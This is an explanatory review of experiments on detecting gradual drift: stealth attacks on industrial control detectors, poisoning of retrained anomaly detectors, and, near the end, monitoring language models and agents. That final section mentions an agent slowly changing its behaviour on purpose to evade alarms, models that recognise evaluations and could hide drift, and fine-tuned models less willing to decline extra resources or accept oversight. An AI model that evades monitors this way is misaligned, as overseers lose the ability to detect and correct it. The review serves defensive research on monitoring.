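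The two experiments differ in both the process and the quality of the model, so they do not show how much each contributed. But they suggest that an operator should not expect a CUSUM to compensate for a poor model. The CUSUM accumulates only the differences between the readings and the model's predictions, and with a crude model it must tolerate large differences even when nothing is wrong.

### Correlated sensors at a working water facility

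The traffic from the US facility came to more than 200 gigabytes. About 92% of the signals in it never changed, 5% switched between a few values and 3% varied continuously. For the continuously varying signals, Urbina and colleagues fitted models that predict each signal from its own past values, and calculated how far an attacker could falsify it in ten minutes without raising an alarm.

The CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test at the same mean time between false alarms. Once the attacker had driven the CUSUM statistic up to its threshold, raising the threshold allowed almost no further deviation. Under the stateless test, every increase in the threshold let the attacker alter the reading more at each step. The recorded data agree with Murguia and Ruths's theoretical results.

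The researchers found 4,310 pairs of signals with a highly significant correlation and studied one of the closest pairs, whose correlation was 0.9996. In both stateless and stateful tests, a model that used both signals left the attacker less room to alter the target signal undetected than a model of that signal alone. This holds only if the attacker controls just one of the two signals. The gain was probably larger than a typical pair would give, since few pairs of sensors are so closely correlated.

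Anand and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of the resources an attacker needs. In an electric motor, for example, the speed limits the possible torque. An attacker who falsifies only the speed may report a combination that the motor cannot produce, and so has to falsify the torque as well. In a standard model of a power network with five generators, an attacker had to control two to six actuators to leave no trace, depending on which generator was under attack. An operator can use such numbers to decide which components to protect first.

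### Attacks on actuators

When an attacker takes over an actuator but not the sensors, the readings remain genuine, so the attacker has to predict how the process will respond, and random disturbances can trigger an alarm. Urbina and colleagues therefore expect attacks on actuators to be harder to hide than attacks on sensors. Testing this on the real pumps would have required switching that damaged them, so they simulated a power grid in which the controller tries to hold the frequency at 60 Hz.

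The attacker had the unrealistic advantage of knowing how much electricity consumers would use at the next step, so the results are upper limits on what a real attacker could do.

A model that used both the controller's commands and the sensor readings reduced the largest possible deviation about tenfold, compared with a model that used only the readings. With either model, the CUSUM was better than the stateless test, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

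The researchers also varied the controller, which few earlier studies had done. With a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current deviation, the attacker could keep the frequency well away from 60 Hz for as long as the attack lasted. Adding an integral term brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. This term makes the controller also respond to the accumulated past deviation, so the correction grows while a deviation lasts. The detector's model accounts for that correction, so the attacker can remain undetected only by reducing the attack, eventually to nothing.

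The integral term thus accumulates small, persistent errors so that the controller can correct them, much as a CUSUM accumulates them for detection. It does not prevent short disturbances, though. The largest temporary deviation could still be high, and in a power grid a sudden frequency deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators. Operators also cannot add integral control everywhere, because several such controllers working in parallel can make a grid unstable.

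Integral control also did not change the long-term effect of attacks on sensors, because a controller that receives false readings accumulates and corrects false deviations. To defend against slow drift, the operator therefore first needs some readings that the attacker cannot change.

### The price in false alarms

Urbina and colleagues compared detectors with each other, whereas Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, compared a CUSUM with no detector at all. They calculated the largest deviation that an attacker could cause despite the CUSUM, as a percentage of what the same attacker could cause without it. They call this percentage the detector's transparency, and a lower value is better for the operator.

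The simulated process was a weight on a spring with some friction, with 20 readings per second. The attack lasted as long as the mean time between false alarms. When false alarms were on average more than 150 readings (7.5 seconds) apart, the attack still had more than 20% of its possible impact. To reduce the impact to 10%, the operator had to accept a false alarm at least every 60 readings (three seconds).

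These numbers apply to one small simulated system, and a slower process would have more time between alarms. But nobody can investigate an alarm every three seconds, so the operator needs a second detector that counts the alarms and reports when there are too many or too few.

Gualandi and Papadopoulos examined a CUSUM that gives a false alarm about every 30 readings, paired with a second detector that counts its alarms. Over 330 readings, the expected number of alarms was 11, and the second detector allowed between 10 and 12. The worst attack that caused no alarms moved the weight by 14.4 units, but the second detector would have caught it because the usual alarms were missing. An attack that caused 10 alarms escaped both detectors and moved the weight by 15.45 units, about 7% further.

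In Hashemi and colleagues' analysis, an attacker who was allowed to trigger alarms had unlimited reach in principle, so a gain of 7% is surprisingly small. This may be partly because the simulated actuators had limited strength. When Gualandi and Papadopoulos reduced that strength, the attacker couldn't move the weight as far, but the CUSUM also made much less difference. With very weak actuators, the transparency came close to 100%, because the actuators restricted the attacker more than the detector did.

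The study's attacker planned the whole attack in advance and ignored random process noise. A more flexible attacker might do somewhat better, though the difference would probably be small, according to the study. The study also could not guarantee finding the worst attack that triggers alarms, so the true gain may exceed 7%.

### What the attacker must know

Nearly all of these studies assume that the attacker fully knows the process, the controller, the detector and its threshold. Anand and colleagues call this a useful but unrealistic worst case. Hashemi and colleagues compare it to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake, since a plant that is safe against such an attacker is also safe against weaker ones.

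In Bai and colleagues' model, an attacker who knows the process and the commands the controller is sending can reach the upper limit on harm without also observing the state of the process.

However, an attacker who wants to push a CUSUM as far as possible with no risk of an alarm has to know the current value of its sum. Murguia and Ruths call it a strong assumption that the attacker knows this value. The detector does not send the sum over the network, so an attacker who intercepts the traffic cannot read it there and would need every observation since the detector started to reconstruct it. A stateless test has no hidden value of this kind, which gives the CUSUM an advantage that the comparison of reachable states leaves out.

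How much it helps to keep the CUSUM's initial sum secret depends on how the operator responds to alarms. Gualandi and Papadopoulos prove that, for the alarm-triggering attacks they study, an attacker who doesn't know the initial sum causes at most one more alarm than an attacker who does. If the operator investigates every alarm thoroughly, the extra alarm may expose the attack. If alarms arrive every few seconds and the operator only counts them, one more is unlikely to be noticed. Secrecy therefore helps most when false alarms are rare, which is also when the CUSUM's threshold is highest.

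The effect of partial knowledge of the process is less clear. An attacker with a slightly wrong model would leave larger residuals than intended, by an amount that depends on the error. Anand and colleagues recommend replacing the single worst case with a probabilistic measure of risk that allows for what an attacker is likely to know. This requires assumptions about the attacker that an operator can rarely check.

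### Where residuals are no help

An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model predicts, no matter what the real process does. Anand and colleagues note that such an attack is provably undetectable if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. A CUSUM does no better than a stateless test against it, because the reported values show no deviation from the prediction to accumulate.

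An attacker can also do harm with much less access if the operator does not measure the quantity that matters. Anand and colleagues give an example with seven connected water tanks, where the operator measures the level in one tank to control the level in another. A simulated attack on the water supply left the measured tank within its alarm limit but substantially disturbed the other one. Adding a sensor to that second tank would probably help more than changing the detection test.

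Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025), in *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, simulated a grid with 39 nodes and found that a fuller physical model, which links the generators' behaviour to the power flow between them, significantly restricts what an undetected attacker can do. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) assumes that some attacks will escape any given detector, so it designs the detector to minimise the harm those attacks can do rather than maximise the share of attacks caught. Urbina and colleagues had proposed a similar criterion for comparing detectors.

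All of these measures assume that an alarm leads to a useful response. Urbina and colleagues consider how to respond one of the biggest open problems, because an automatic response to a false alarm can itself do damage. In earlier work, members of the group had a controller ignore its sensors after an alarm and rely on the model's predictions. They judged that system by whether a false alarm could ever drive the process into an unsafe state, rather than by how often false alarms occurred.

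## Experiments on detectors whose baseline moves

Most of the plant detectors described above compared readings with a model that engineers had fitted once. Many other detectors keep updating their baseline, because harmless drift would repeatedly set off alarms if it were fixed. Traffic on a computer network, for example, varies with the time of day and the programs people use.

A controlled plant can drift too. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. The process had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it.

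Some detectors update their baseline using a moving reference window, which can make them miss a steady climb. Others retrain a model at regular intervals on recent data, usually after removing everything that triggered an alarm. Experiments have measured how much less these detectors catch when someone exploits the updates, and how well various defences work.

### Changes that window comparisons miss

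Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that the common detectors that compare two windows of data miss some streams that change, even with unlimited data in every window. With unlimited data there is no random noise, so any difference between the two windows' distributions would trigger an alarm. In the missed streams, the data in the two windows have exactly the same overall distribution, so a better distance measure does not help.

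The reference window determines which streams a detector misses. A detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows misses any cycle exactly as long as the window. With a fixed reference window, it misses such a cycle only if the cycle averages out to the reference data. With a reference window that keeps growing, it misses a stream that varies during the initial reference period and then settles at that period's average.

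A slow ramp is not one of these streams. A steady climb always makes the newer window differ from the older one, and with unlimited data a detector could find that difference however gentle the slope. Real detectors miss slow ramps only because of noise, so collecting more data per unit of time would help detect ramps but not the cycles.

Hinder and colleagues tested five detectors on five kinds of artificial stream, each 1,000 observations long, with 500 runs for each combination. The detectors used fixed, growing or sliding reference windows, and the fixed and growing windows started with 100 or 150 observations. The researchers recorded the smallest p-value from each run. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would cause a difference at least as large as the one observed.

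In 10 of the 25 combinations, the smallest p-value was above 0.2 in at least nine runs out of ten, so no ordinary threshold would have triggered an alarm. In the other 15, it was 0.02 or less in at least nine runs out of ten. The results matched the theory with one exception.

The streams that escaped were also more regular than chance would predict. A stream of this length contains about eight separate windows to compare with the reference. If nothing changed and the comparisons were independent, all eight p-values would exceed 0.2 in only about 17% of runs. An operator could therefore look for p-values that stay suspiciously high, just as the operator of a control system might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped.

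Running detectors with different windows side by side is a more direct defence, because a stream then has to go undetected by all of them. Hinder and colleagues also show that a detector that looks for any change within a single block, instead of comparing two blocks, does not have this weakness. It can still miss a change that is small compared with the noise. Detectors that update only after each complete chunk of data do worse, because they can miss any change within a chunk.

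The same blind spot can be useful, because an operator who knows the length of a harmless cycle can choose a window that keeps the detector from flagging it. Water companies can look for leaks by monitoring pipe pressure, but pressure also follows daily and weekly cycles in demand. In a test on a water network, a detector that compared one-day windows flagged weekends, while one that compared one-week windows mainly flagged the leak.

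### A network detector that retrained every week

A detector that retrains on incoming data can learn from data an attacker supplies. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured the effect in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The network's operators recorded traffic on each link every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

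The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. On Abilene, four patterns captured most of the normal variation in traffic across the links. The detector subtracted these patterns from the traffic and raised an alarm if the remainder was too large. Each week it used the patterns from the week before.

The attacker in the study wants to send a flood of traffic along one route without triggering an alarm. In the weeks before the flood, the attacker adds extra traffic to that route so that the detector learns to treat large fluctuations there as normal. The table combines results from the 2008 paper with one from a longer 2009 study by the same group.

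| Extra traffic before the attack | Share of floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% for one week | about 8% |
| 10% for one week | 24% |
| 10% for one week, attacker sees the whole network and its future traffic | 38% |
| Rising by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |

Rubinstein and colleagues call the attack in the last row a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice slowly warming water. Before retraining, the detector discards anything it flagged, but each week's increase is small enough that much of the extra traffic remains. The retrained model is then less likely to flag the following week's increase. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper from 2009, the slow version needs much less extra traffic and takes only moderately longer.

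In 2009, Chan-Tin and colleagues described a related "frog-boiling" attack on systems that assign computers coordinates to estimate the network delays between them. A series of small false reports can gradually distort the coordinates even though each report looks plausible.

The 50% figure comes from simulated weeks of traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports that the six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week, so the simulated weeks all followed the same underlying pattern. This should have been an easy case for the detector. The result shows that regular retraining can be unsafe even when traffic is stable. It does not show how ordinary drift would affect the attacker, whose preparations might also stop working when the traffic changed.

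Each simulated flood in the one-week tests lasted a single five-minute interval, and the percentages are averages over all 144 routes and all times of the week. A flood that lasted an hour would give the detector twelve chances to catch it. How much that helps depends on why the detector misses floods. If the poisoning makes it miss almost every flood on some routes, it would also miss an hour-long flood in most of the twelve intervals on those routes.

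### Medians instead of means and variances

Using more patterns in PCA did not protect the detector. ANTIDOTE, the detector after which the 2009 paper is named, instead changes how PCA measures variation. Ordinary PCA looks for the patterns with the greatest variance. Variance depends on squared deviations, so a few very large values can determine the result. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. It also sets the alarm threshold from medians and allows for large residuals being more common than a normal distribution predicts.

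Medians help limit how far an attacker can move the baseline. In the running example, an attacker who replaces 10% of the scores can move the median by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, but can move the mean any distance by making the false scores large enough.

In one demonstration, extra traffic turned ordinary PCA's main pattern sharply towards the route the attacker wanted to use, while the pattern found by ANTIDOTE, the robust method, moved noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate amounts of extra traffic brought the PCA detector close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE balanced missed floods against false alarms much better, and protected nearly every route. It performed about as well as ordinary PCA when nobody interfered with the data, so an operator would lose little by using it as a precaution.

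Robust estimation protects against a minority of extreme values. But if an agent can move every score by 0.1, the median also moves by 0.1, and no score looks like an outlier. A defence based on medians therefore works much better against someone who adds data to a stream than against someone who controls the process that generates it.

Other models may also be less affected by contaminated training data than ordinary PCA. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, a set of slides, reports that a neural detector lost less sensitivity than a PCA-based one when both were retrained on contaminated data.

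### How far an attacker can move the baseline

The Abilene experiments measured particular attacks, whereas Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived limits on what any attacker could achieve against a simpler detector. The detector represents each observation as a point and uses the average of past points, the centroid, as its baseline. It raises an alarm if a new point is further from the centroid than a fixed radius, and otherwise includes the point in the average.

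The attacker tries to move the centroid far enough towards a harmful point outside the radius for the detector to accept that point. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state. They measure the centroid's movement, D, in radii.

Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, each new point has less influence than the one before. After i points the centroid can have moved by at most

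D ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

so the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had already obtained an exponential result for this case in 2006. But a detector that remembers everything adapts ever more slowly to innocent changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

If the detector instead keeps a fixed number n of points in memory, the influence of a new point never declines. Each accepted point can move the centroid by 1/n of a radius, so i points can move it by i/n of a radius. The table compares the two cases for n = 1,000.

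| Distance in radii | Points needed, growing memory | Points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The difference is very large for long distances and negligible for short ones. Only short distances mattered in Kloft and Laskov's data, which consisted of ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 known exploits (requests that take advantage of flaws in web servers). No exploit was more than 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so keeping every request would have given little protection against any of them.

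Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the old point most similar to each new one, to try to keep its memory varied. The centroid still moved in proportion to the number of injected points. In simulations with many dimensions, it moved even faster than when the detector discarded an average point. When the memory held 250 real web requests, replacing between 2% and 35% of them (5 to about 88 requests) was enough to hide each exploit.

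### Genuine data pull the baseline back

These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a real website, most requests come from ordinary users. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the data and the centroid has already moved by D. Each of the attacker's points can push it forward by 1/n of a radius, while each genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected movement can never exceed

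ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attacker continues. An attacker with 10% of the data can move the centroid by at most 0.11 radii on average.

This explains an apparent conflict with the first section, where a moving average followed a climbing mean without limit. The agent there shifted the whole process, so no unaffected scores remained to pull the average back. The limit in the formula disappears when the agent's share is 100%. An operator who relies on this limit therefore needs to know that a large part of the data comes from sources the attacker cannot influence.

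The formula also assumes that the detector accepts all genuine points. Once the centroid has moved, some genuine points on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centroid back. The attacker's progress then speeds up, which makes more genuine points fall outside.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate and stop updating when it exceeds a cap α. In their mathematical model, the detector returns to a safe earlier state instead. The largest expected movement is then

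(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The extra terms account for the rejected genuine points, which would have pulled the baseline hardest in the other direction. When the cap is zero, the formula reduces to the simpler one. The table gives the limit for several caps.

| Attacker's share of the data | No genuine data rejected | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
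| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

A strict cap keeps the limit close to its lowest possible value. With a loose cap of 10%, an attacker who controls 5% of the data might move the centroid about as far as one who controls 15% could under a strict cap.

The predictions agreed well with simulations on the recorded web requests. For the exploit furthest from the boundary, the formula without a cap predicted the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the closest exploit, the prediction was 5.5%, and the attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. These simulations ran for up to ten times as many points as the detector could remember, so lack of time alone does not explain the failures.

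Kloft and Laskov considered a 0.5% cap on the false-alarm rate practical for a detector that normally rejects 0.1% of genuine requests. They suggested holding back new data, for instance for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. The research institute received about 14,500 requests a day, so the normal rate would mean about 15 false alarms a day and the cap about 73. A day's data would easily be enough to tell the two rates apart, but a system with only a few hundred observations a day would need much longer.

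The cap requires someone to determine which alarms are false. It can also stop updates just when the baseline needs updating, because a sudden innocent change also raises the false-alarm rate. An attacker might even send junk to trigger the cap and keep the baseline out of date. Kloft and Laskov did not analyse attacks that aim to cause false alarms.

### Retrained neural detectors in industrial plants

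An attacker who takes over a sensor in a plant controls all of its readings, so no genuine readings from that sensor correct the baseline. But the other sensors may still give genuine readings. Modelling correlated sensors together reduced the amount of falsification that could go undetected in the recordings from the US water facility, and it might also make a retrained detector hard to poison.

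In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The data came from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore and covered seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

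The researchers chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, such as reporting a low water level to make a tank overflow. Their simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could gradually alter a sensor's readings between retrainings. Altered readings that triggered an alarm did not enter the training data. The retrained detector also had to raise no false alarms on normal data, since these might reveal the poisoning.

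The attacker could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after the researchers had made them smaller. One of the four was then so small that the detector missed it without any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model completely prevented the poisoning for the other three. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where the normal range of a signal is 1, prevented it in the remaining case. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors were much harder to manipulate than neural networks used for tasks like image recognition.

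The extended study of 2022 overturned much of this conclusion. It tested seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. All seven succeeded when the detector examined very short sequences of readings, and six also succeeded at every longer length tested, up to 30 readings. Hiding an attack took between 1 and 39 batches of altered data. The attacker also succeeded on data from two water-distribution systems.

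Additional signals did not give the same protection in the extended study, even though for two of the attacks it modelled the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020. The studies recreated the attacks, scaled the data and retrained the detector differently, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Such details can determine whether a detector resists poisoning, so the earlier result is not a reliable guide for operators.

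### When the plant reacts

In a running plant, the controllers react to false readings, which changes other signals and may reveal the attack. Recorded data cannot show this reaction, so Kravchik and colleagues also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They designed four attacks, each of which falsifies one sensor for two to three hours and later forces a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant.

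| False reading | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Batches of altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow too high | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow too high | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow too low | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow constant | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help the operator, so the detector gave no useful warning of any of the four attacks.

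The attacker needed a lot of preparation, though. The altered data could themselves shut down the plant too early, depending on the exact state of the process. The researchers had to run many simulated trials to predict whether this would happen and how the other signals would respond. One of their two methods for generating altered data was too erratic to use on the simulator. Few attackers would have such an accurate simulation of their target, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that results on recorded data are a poor guide to what would happen in a working plant.

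They also tested attackers who were wrong about the detector. Data designed to poison the autoencoder failed to hide an attack from a different kind of neural network in all 70 cases, although they reduced its reconstruction error by a similar amount. The poisoning often still worked when the attacker was wrong only about the sequence length, especially if the detector used longer sequences than the attacker had assumed. Secrecy can therefore help, but Kloft and Laskov advise against depending on it, because an attacker who can observe the same data as the detector can often reconstruct approximately what it has learned.

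### Defences for retrained plant detectors

One of the three defences Kravchik and colleagues tried was lowering the alarm threshold. This forced the attacker to use more batches of altered data, and below a certain threshold the poisoning failed. On the water-treatment data, the operator could have lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 for more protection without causing false alarms. A plant with noisier signals may have less room to lower it.

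Longer sequences also usually made poisoning harder, but they slightly reduced the detector's overall accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

The third defence ran two detectors at once, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raised an alarm if either found an anomaly. On artificial signals, the number of batches the attacker needed rose as follows.

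| Size of the attack | Short sequences only | Long sequences only | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 62 |

The pair of detectors did not prevent poisoning, but the larger attack took about eight times as much work against the pair as against the better single detector. The extra batches also allow more time in which an operator might notice something or the process might drift and undo the attacker's work. The researchers found that, on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could eventually make the detector accept almost any attack.

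The exception was an attack outside the range of values the network could produce. The network's last layer limited its output to between −1 and 1, and retraining could not change this limit. Normal signals stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, so if a signal was already at the top of its normal range, the attacker could hide an increase of at most 0.5, however long they prepared.

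## Experiments on language models and AI agents

Operators increasingly need to monitor systems built on large language models. A model that can use tools, such as file systems or email, can act as an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. Its behaviour can drift unintentionally, for example after a provider updates the model or as a conversation grows longer. An agent could also change its behaviour slowly on purpose to avoid triggering an alarm. Most published experiments study unintended drift, or gradual drift that researchers scripted in advance.

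### Turning text into scores

To give a change detector numbers to monitor, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests recording each interaction as a prompt, a reply and any feedback, and calculating a score from that record. The score might show whether an answer was correct or whether the model refused a request. For an agent, an operator can also count how often it uses each tool. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUMs to how surprising an agent's steps are compared with healthy runs.

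The theorems assume independent scores and a known baseline, neither of which is realistic here. Users adapt their prompts to earlier replies, and a model that receives the whole conversation as input may build on its own mistakes. Xie therefore suggests testing for a change in how each score depends on what came before, rather than for a change in one fixed distribution.

Treating correlated answers as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models 30 questions, each in six wordings. Answers to the same question were so similar that the 180 answers could carry as little information as 60 independent ones.

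The baseline is uncertain because users, models and the documents a system retrieves all change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often require the distribution before the change to be known or simple, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. It also reports that operators often have another language model grade the outputs, and this grader can drift too.

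*Who Drifted* (2026) uses two datasets to compare ways of detecting such drift. The usual method, which repeatedly applies an ordinary significance test to recent scores, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up over a long stream. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms within the limit but missed a small but real shift towards lenient grades.

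The best method in the comparison was an e-process, which limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm. It gave false alarms on 3% of the streams and detected 83% to 100% of drifts, depending on the type.

### How much depends on the reference examples

A monitor for text may use examples of good and bad behaviour instead of a numerical baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes such a monitor for coding agents. It looks for "persona drift", such as an agent forgetting a user's instructions or inventing an earlier agreement.

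The monitor uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor compares each user prompt with two sets of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other describing known mistakes. It issues an alert if the prompt is much closer to the mistakes than to the good habits.

Wang measured the monitor's accuracy on 100 prompts as the probability that it ranks a random problematic prompt as worse than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 0.5. The first version used general maxims as its reference sentences and scored 0.51. Rewriting them as concrete descriptions of tasks raised the score to 0.79. A better embedding model added about 0.04. A more elaborate way of comparing sentences took 36 times as long and added less than 0.001.

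Wang then added ten reference examples based on the monitor's errors, which raised the score to 0.92. That figure is too favourable, because the errors came from the same 100 prompts used for scoring. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for separate prompts from real sessions, although the main text says the results of that test are still to come.

The monitor scores the user's prompts, not the model's replies, so it provides only indirect evidence about the model's behaviour. It is also stateless, like a Shewhart chart. The experiment is therefore more informative about choosing a baseline than about catching slow drift.

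### A decline that starts before the baseline

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested detectors on 100-turn conversations. At each turn, the user reported a change, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each took part in 30 conversations under two conditions. In one condition, the model received the full conversation so far, and in the other, only the latest turn and a correct summary of the current state.

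When the models received the full history, they answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. Accuracy fell this way even in conversations whose questions never became harder. In those conversations, the models that received a correct summary answered 82% to 86% of questions correctly after turn 20.

The decline began at the first turn, so no detector could establish a healthy baseline. A baseline from earlier conversations would not have helped either if those conversations had declined in the same way. Inspectors who rely on material balances also lack a healthy baseline when a loss begins before the first balance.

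In most uses, an operator does not know the correct answers and has to rely on other signs of quality, which were misleading here. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between repeated replies to the same prompt rose from 0.94 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure of whether each reply contradicted itself changed only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that had the wrong stock figure could still reason from it consistently.

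The correct summaries removed this early decline, so Şenol could test whether detectors noticed scheduled changes in question difficulty. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected a change within 33 turns in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma, and the early decline cannot explain these failures.

One cause was that the monitor averaged 20 scores and then ignored the first 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual scores, with the first 30 turns as its baseline. It detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. However, it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change with Llama, and it raised none with GPT-4o-mini, the model used to set its threshold. The threshold therefore did not carry over reliably between models.

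A more basic cause was the lack of data. The table gives the smallest drop from 0.8 accuracy that a monitor could detect with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm probability. The middle columns come from a formula for a 20-turn average, and the last column comes from simulations of the detectors in the study.

| Conversations pooled | One test | 67 tests | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
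| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The actual drops were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a single conversation was usually too short to reveal them. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM detected all the scheduled changes in both models. It also gave a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams without a change, but four streams are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

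Pooling helps when the same drift affects every conversation. If an agent changes its behaviour in only one of six conversations, pooling divides the shift by six but the noise only by about 2.4, which makes the change harder to detect. To cover both cases, an operator would need to monitor individual conversations as well as the pool.

### Changes that an overall score conceals

Kaplan compared versions of a model rather than monitoring a continuous stream. The study fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and measured changes in the models' "disposition", meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight.

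In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared the original Qwen model with a version trained only on harmful advice. An overall score across seven tendencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 points. These questions tested whether the model would decline resources or access beyond what its task required. The first run had few questions, and in a larger test with new ones, the share fell by 12 points.

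Averaging makes such a change easy to miss. If seven tendencies count equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the overall score by less than 3 points. Monitoring each tendency separately avoids this, but the operator then has to control the total false-alarm rate across several tests.

The result also depended on whether Qwen reasoned step by step before answering. The next table shows the percentage-point change in acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

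| Harmful share of training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The version trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed a test with reasoning switched on, but it did much worse with reasoning switched off. Kaplan found no sign that the model was planning to deceive anyone, and its written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. An operator who monitors the model only with reasoning on could still miss a large change that appears when someone switches reasoning off to save time or money.

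Comparisons between model versions can also miss small steps. Without reasoning, the version trained on 25% harmful advice differed from the reference by 4.7 points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. A provider who compared each update only with the previous one could miss a series of changes that small, even if they added up to a large change.

The instrument cannot detect drift that a model hides when it recognises the test. Kaplan reviews studies showing that recent models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, though the studies differ on how much this affects behaviour. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity, but did not test either defence against deliberate concealment.

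### A scripted agent that changes its tool use

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) tested gradual drift in a simulated agent. A simple program stood in for the language model and chose among six tools, ranging from safe ones that read data to risky ones that execute commands. After 50 steps of normal behaviour, the share of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15% over 200 steps. The agent also began to delegate tasks through longer chains of other agents.

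A set of rules that prohibited certain tools and very long chains never triggered, and could not have, because none of the six tools was prohibited and the chains stayed well below the limit. The experiment illustrates that rules about single actions cannot catch a change in the mix of permitted actions, but it does not show how often rules would fail in practice.

Fernandez also kept a fixed record of the first 50 steps. A monitor combined the divergence of current tool use from that record, the average riskiness of the tools, and the change in the length of delegation chains. In six runs, it raised an alarm 118 to 140 steps after the drift began (126 on average).

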